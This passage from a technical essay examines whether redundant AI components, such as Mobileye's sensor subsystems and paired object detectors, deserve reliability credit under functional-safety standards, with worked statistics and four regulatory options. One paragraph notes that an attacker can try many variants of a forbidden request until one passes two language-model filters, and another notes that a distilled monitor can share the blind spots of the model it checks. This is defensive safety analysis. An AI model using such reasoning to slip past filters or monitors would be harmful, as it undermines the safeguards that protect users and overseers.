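Dividing by P(r₂) shows that c limits how many times more likely one subsystem is to fail when the other has failed. A 2oo3 vote misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. If each subsystem misses with probability at most p, both members of any given pair miss with probability at most cp². There are three pairs, so the vote misses with probability at most 3cp². The same bound holds for false dangers, or "ghosts", so the probability of either error is at most 6cp².

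With c at 1, a total of 10⁻⁹ allows p to be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that around 10⁵ examples are enough to test each subsystem, compared with 10⁹ for the whole system. The table gives the requirement at 95% confidence under different assumptions, treating each hour as one case. Without redundancy, the same target would take 3 billion hours of testing.

| Assumed dependence | Allowed failure probability of each subsystem, per hour | Hours without a failure needed to show it |
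|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 230,000 |
| c = 10 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 730,000 |
| c = 100 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 million |
| Conditional failure probability of 1% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 180 million |
| Conditional failure probability of 10% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.8 billion |

The rows for c are the best support for Mobileye's method. The test hours grow only with the square root of c, so the method still reduces the data needed by more than 99.9% when a failure of one subsystem makes a failure of another 100 times more likely.

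The two bottom rows show that even a large c can mean little sharing when failures are rare. At p = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, a c of 100 means that a subsystem shares about one failure in 775 with a given partner. That is far less than the 1% in the next row, and far below anything researchers have measured for learned components. The detectors FCOS and SSD have a conditional failure probability of 36% and an average error rate of 19.6%, so their c is only 1.8. If both improved until they failed on one case in 77,000 and still shared 36% of their failures, c would be about 28,000. A small c measured on components with high error rates is therefore weak evidence that c would be small for more reliable ones.

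Mobileye also cannot easily check c at the failure rates it needs. Showing that c is at most 10 when p is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ would require about 23,000 failures of one subsystem with no joint failure among them, which would take about 1.8 billion hours to observe.

The physics of the sensors is a better argument than the formula. Radar works in bad weather but can fail because of irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report false ones, so counting misses and false detections separately removes much of the apparent overlap. These differences are good reasons to expect less dependence than between two camera networks, but they don't show that c is 1, or even 100, because an object that is rare in everybody's training data could still defeat the software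 behind all three sensors.

Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a revised design with two subsystems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, which the company tested in separate fleets. Because radar and lidar are now in the same channel, weaknesses they share no longer link failures across the two channels. But with only two channels, a majority vote can't correct an error in one of them. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports danger, adding the second channel reduces missed hazards but increases false detections, so the 2017 formula no longer applies.

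Mobileye claimed that validation would take tens of thousands of hours instead of millions. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compared the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. The comparison works for unrelated software bugs, but less well for two channels that sense the same road and feed the same set of safety rules.

Mobileye has since put both subsystems into one vehicle. On its product page, *True Redundancy*, the company promises a "significantly higher mean time between failures", but its announcement of the first combined vehicles says only that the design is "believed to deliver" a higher one. Neither gives a joint failure rate. The trade outlet aeemobility reports in *Mobileye* that the company's new imaging radar can detect the surroundings without cameras or lidar. If the radar can do this well enough for driving,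 Mobileye could return to a vote among three subsystems.

### What it takes to measure a low β

Suppose a developer wants to show that the conditional failure probability of a pair, here called β, is at most 1%. If β were 1%, the probability of seeing no joint failure among n failures of one component would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 failures with no joint failure among them support the claim with 95% confidence. If the component fails on one case in 1,000, the developer needs about 299,000 labelled cases to collect that many failures.

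The developer could then claim that the pair fails on at most 1/1,000 × 1% = 10⁻⁵ of cases. But the developer could have tested the pair directly for that probability, which takes about 300,000 cases without a joint failure. Estimating β afresh therefore saves no testing, whatever the target, because the joint failure is the rare event in both tests.

| What the developer knows beforehand | What the test has to show | Cases needed |
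|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The pair fails on at most 10⁻⁵ of cases | 300,000 without a joint failure |
| One component fails on 1 case in 1,000 | β is at most 1% | 299,000 without a joint failure |
| β is at most 1%, from earlier pairs | One component fails on at most 1 case in 1,000 | 3,000 without a failure |

The data saving appears only in the last row, where β comes from another source. The saving is a factor of 100, the inverse of β. Werling and colleagues save the same proportion of data in their example by assuming independence.

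The test is also hard to pass. A pair whose β is exactly 1% has only a 5% chance of passing, which requires 299 failures without a joint one. To have an 80% chance, its β would have to be about 0.07%. The pairs researchers have measured have a β of 36% or more, and a pair like that would usually fail the test within the first three failures.

Labelling adds to the cost. A computer can easily list the cases where two detectors disagree so that a person can review them. But that list omits cases where both miss the same pedestrian. To find those, somebody has to establish by other means what was on the road, even when both detectors reported nothing.

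### Testing on hard cases

Developers can collect failures much faster by choosing difficult cases. TR 5469 recommends this for rare events with serious consequences, with each included in the test data in proportion to its risk instead of its frequency.

Suppose that 1% of cases in service are hard, and that a detector fails on 10% of those and never on the rest, so that it fails on one case in 1,000 overall. Producing 299 failures then takes about 2,990 hard cases, compared with 299,000 cases drawn from service as a whole. If none of the 299 is a joint failure, the 1% limit on β also holds in service, because every failure in service happens on a hard case.

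Testing the pair directly on hard cases reduces the number of cases needed by the same factor, so estimating β still doesn't reduce the amount of testing. About 3,000 hard cases without a joint failure are enough to show that the pair fails on at most 0.1% of hard cases, and therefore on at most 10⁻⁵ of all cases.

Both results depend on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the detectors also share a blind spot among the supposedly easy cases, such as a kind of vehicle that nobody thought to include, and it makes both fail on one case in every 20,000. The pair then fails five times as often as the target allows, and a test on hard cases would never reveal the problem. Ruling out such blind spots takes about 300,000 ordinary cases, as before. A test on hard cases can reject a bad pair with relatively few cases, but to accept a good pair, the developer also needs an argument that the list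 of hard cases is complete.

### What would let a value transfer

Borrowing a β could save a great deal, so the justification for doing so matters. An engineer who uses the Norwegian value for pressure transmitters assumes that the next plant resembles the six in the study. That assumption is already doubtful for hardware, and it is more doubtful for AI components.

The mix of failures has to be stable, because the same two detectors can have a different β when the share of night driving changes. A narrow operating domain, which a general-purpose language model lacks, helps keep the mix stable. BMW's system, for example, works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, which rules out many of the conditions that could change β.

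Estimating a pair's β from other pairs also requires a group of similar pairs. If a developer measured 59 pairs and all had a β below some limit, the developer could be 95% confident that at least 95% of such pairs do. This holds only for pairs from the same population, and nobody has settled whether that population is all pairs of detectors from different suppliers, only those with different sensors, or some other group. The 21 detector pairs that Nagao and Machida tested come from seven detectors, so they are not 21 independent pieces of evidence.

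Measures that are supposed to lower β need a known effect. TR 5469 suggests increasing diversity by using different teams, labelling rules, problem formulations, training data, hardware, sensors, self-checks and types of AI. These all sound sensible, but the list doesn't rank them or quantify their effects. In the simulated driving test, the two YOLO detectors had about twice the β of the unrelated FCOS and SSD. This suggests that using detectors from different families helps, but a few pairs tested on one set of images can't show how much.

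An assessor must also be able to see what the components share. Anyone who inspects a vessel can find the common tap, but two AI models from different suppliers can share training data or a base model without the buyer knowing. One may even have learned from the other's outputs, a practice called distillation. TR 5469 gives an example of this kind, in which developers train a simpler network on a model's output and use it, with labelled data, to predict how far to trust the model. Such a monitor could easily have the same blind spots as the model and miss the errors it is meant to catch.

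Simulations suggest how much hidden coupling can matter. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compares designs for automated cars in which one or more extra channels can take over. Cars with two channels collided more often when the same weakness affected both, although they stayed safe in two of the seven tests. Adding a third channel helped, even though that channel was limited.

An attacker will look for a weakness that two AI components share, whereas corrosion affects a pair of valves without any such search. Suppose two language models check messages and both let through one in 10,000 of an attacker's variations on a forbidden request. An attacker who can try 10,000 variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and one who learns from each attempt will need fewer. A β measured on ordinary messages doesn't apply to an attacker's messages, which rules out a borrowed credit for most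 message filters. Attackers are less of a problem for a detector in a closed factory.

Finally, the measured β has to remain valid after each update. Morikawa and Matsubara point out that engineers can't trace the effects of retraining in fine detail, so they have to validate the whole learned system again. Retraining one component can change β even if that component then makes fewer mistakes. If a supplier updates its model every three months, the developer who measured β at 1% needs another 299,000 labelled cases each quarter, or evidence that β stays low from one version to the next. A developer who measured β for many successive versions and found it low each time would have such evidence, a reference class like those nuclear analysts use for their priors.

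### What the standards allow

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the published edition of TR 5469, is still current. As a technical report, it offers guidance and sets no requirements. It describes three architectures, which developers can combine:

- a simpler back-up without AI, which takes over when a monitor detects a problem;
- a supervisor that keeps the AI's output within safe limits;
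- several learned components with a voter.

Its clause on redundancy gives no numerical credit. Under the clause, developers may argue that redundant networks are free from common-cause failures, and they should demonstrate this through simulation. But simulation cannot establish this. Even 300,000 simulated cases without a joint failure would only show that the pair fails on at most 10⁻⁵ of such cases, and a simulator omits whatever its designers overlooked, as the aviation industry once overlooked volcanic ash.

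ISO/IEC are working on TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469 that will contain requirements. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements* began as a single project, which the committee closed in May 2024 and replaced with three parts, covering requirements (Part 1), guidance (Part 2) and examples of application (Part 3). The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. According to the German standards body DIN, Part 1 covers architectures for AI inside a safety function and for safety functions without AI that guard an AI system. Part 1 would be a natural place for a credit, if the committee wanted one. The British standards body BSI adds that the work covers in general terms how security threats affect safety, which TR 5469 also discusses.

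ISO 26262, a standard for cars, comes closest to offering a credit, through a rule called decomposition. The standard has four integrity levels, from A to D, with D the strictest. Developers can split a level D requirement between two elements that each meet level B, if the elements are sufficiently independent. This reduces the rigour required in developing each element, but it doesn't provide a factor by which to divide a failure probability. Morikawa and Matsubara know of no other way to lower the level of a learned component once the hazard analysis has set it. Two networks that share a third or more of their failures would be hard to justify as sufficiently independent.

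Werling and colleagues see a more basic problem in the standards. Under ISO 26262, developers are expected to correct every error they find, which is impossible for a perception system. ISO/PAS 8800, the newer specification on AI in road vehicles, starts after somebody has divided the car's overall risk target into error rates for its components. That division is the hard step, and it includes allowing for dependence. ISO is already reworking the specification, and in February 2026 it added two proposed parts to its programme, one on definitions and concepts and the other on general requirements (ISO, 2026).

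### Four ways to treat a redundant pair

Regulators and standards committees could respond in four ways. The table applies each one to a component that fails on one case in 1,000. The cap of 2 is an example, and the last row assumes a second channel that catches 95% of the AI's failures.

| Option | Claimed failure probability of the pair | New evidence needed on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| No credit | 1 in 1,000 | None |
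| Credit capped at a factor of 2 | 1 in 2,000 | A check that the components are not copies or close relatives |
| Credit measured for one domain and version | 1 in 100,000 | 299,000 labelled cases without a joint failure |
| Credit only for a second channel without AI | 1 in 20,000 | Evidence for the 95%, and a search for shared inputs |

**No credit** is the simplest rule and the hardest to abuse. Developers can still add a second component for whatever benefit it brings, and they can claim that benefit by testing the pair as a whole. The best argument against the rule is that it treats a carefully diversified pair the same as two copies of one model. A developer with a limited budget will therefore spend it on making one model slightly better, even where a second model would prevent more accidents.

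**A capped credit** limits how far a pair's reliability can be overstated. When either of two components can trigger the safe action, the pair misses no more dangers than one component alone, so a credit of 2 can overstate its reliability by at most a factor of 2, and a credit of 100 by a factor of 100. If each component fails 1 time in 1,000 and the pair shares 77% of its failures, the pair's true failure probability is about 1 in 1,300, against a claimed 1 in 2,000. The main objection is that so small a credit rarely matters, since each SIL band spans a factor of ten. Committees would face pressure to raise the cap and would have no data for deciding where to stop. Developers might also treat the credit as an entitlement and buy the cheapest second model that qualifies.

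**A measured credit** is the only one of the four based on evidence about the two AI components in question. It also rewards developers for finding combinations that fail on different cases. But a developer who has done the measurement can claim the joint failure probability directly, so calling the result a credit adds nothing to the first certificate. The credit becomes useful only later, if regulators collect results from many pairs and versions and find that low values persist. Until then, each update cancels the credit, and an attacker can make it irrelevant at any time.

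**A credit only for a second channel without AI** has the best engineering precedent. Developers can build that channel to the integrity level the function requires and treat the AI as having no safety role, as Morikawa and Matsubara explain for a safety monitor. A fixed set of rules has no training data to share with the AI, and it doesn't change when the AI does. *SafetyNet* (2021) tested a fallback layer that checks the path proposed by a learned driving planner and substitutes a safer one if necessary. In simulation, the layer reduced close calls by 40% and collisions by 95%. The drop in collisions is a factor of 20, far more than any of the measured pairs of learned components would achieve.

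The car also became 29.5% more passive, and TR 5469 warns that if the limits are too simple, the AI imitates the limiter and no longer serves a purpose. Removing AI from the second channel doesn't remove every shared cause of failure. The fallback layer checks the path against the predicted movements of other road users, so it can't protect a pedestrian whom the perception system has missed. The strongest objection is that many tasks have no adequate second channel without AI. Radar and a few rules are enough to stop a car in front of a wall, but no list of rules can reliably recognise a dangerous instruction in ordinary prose.
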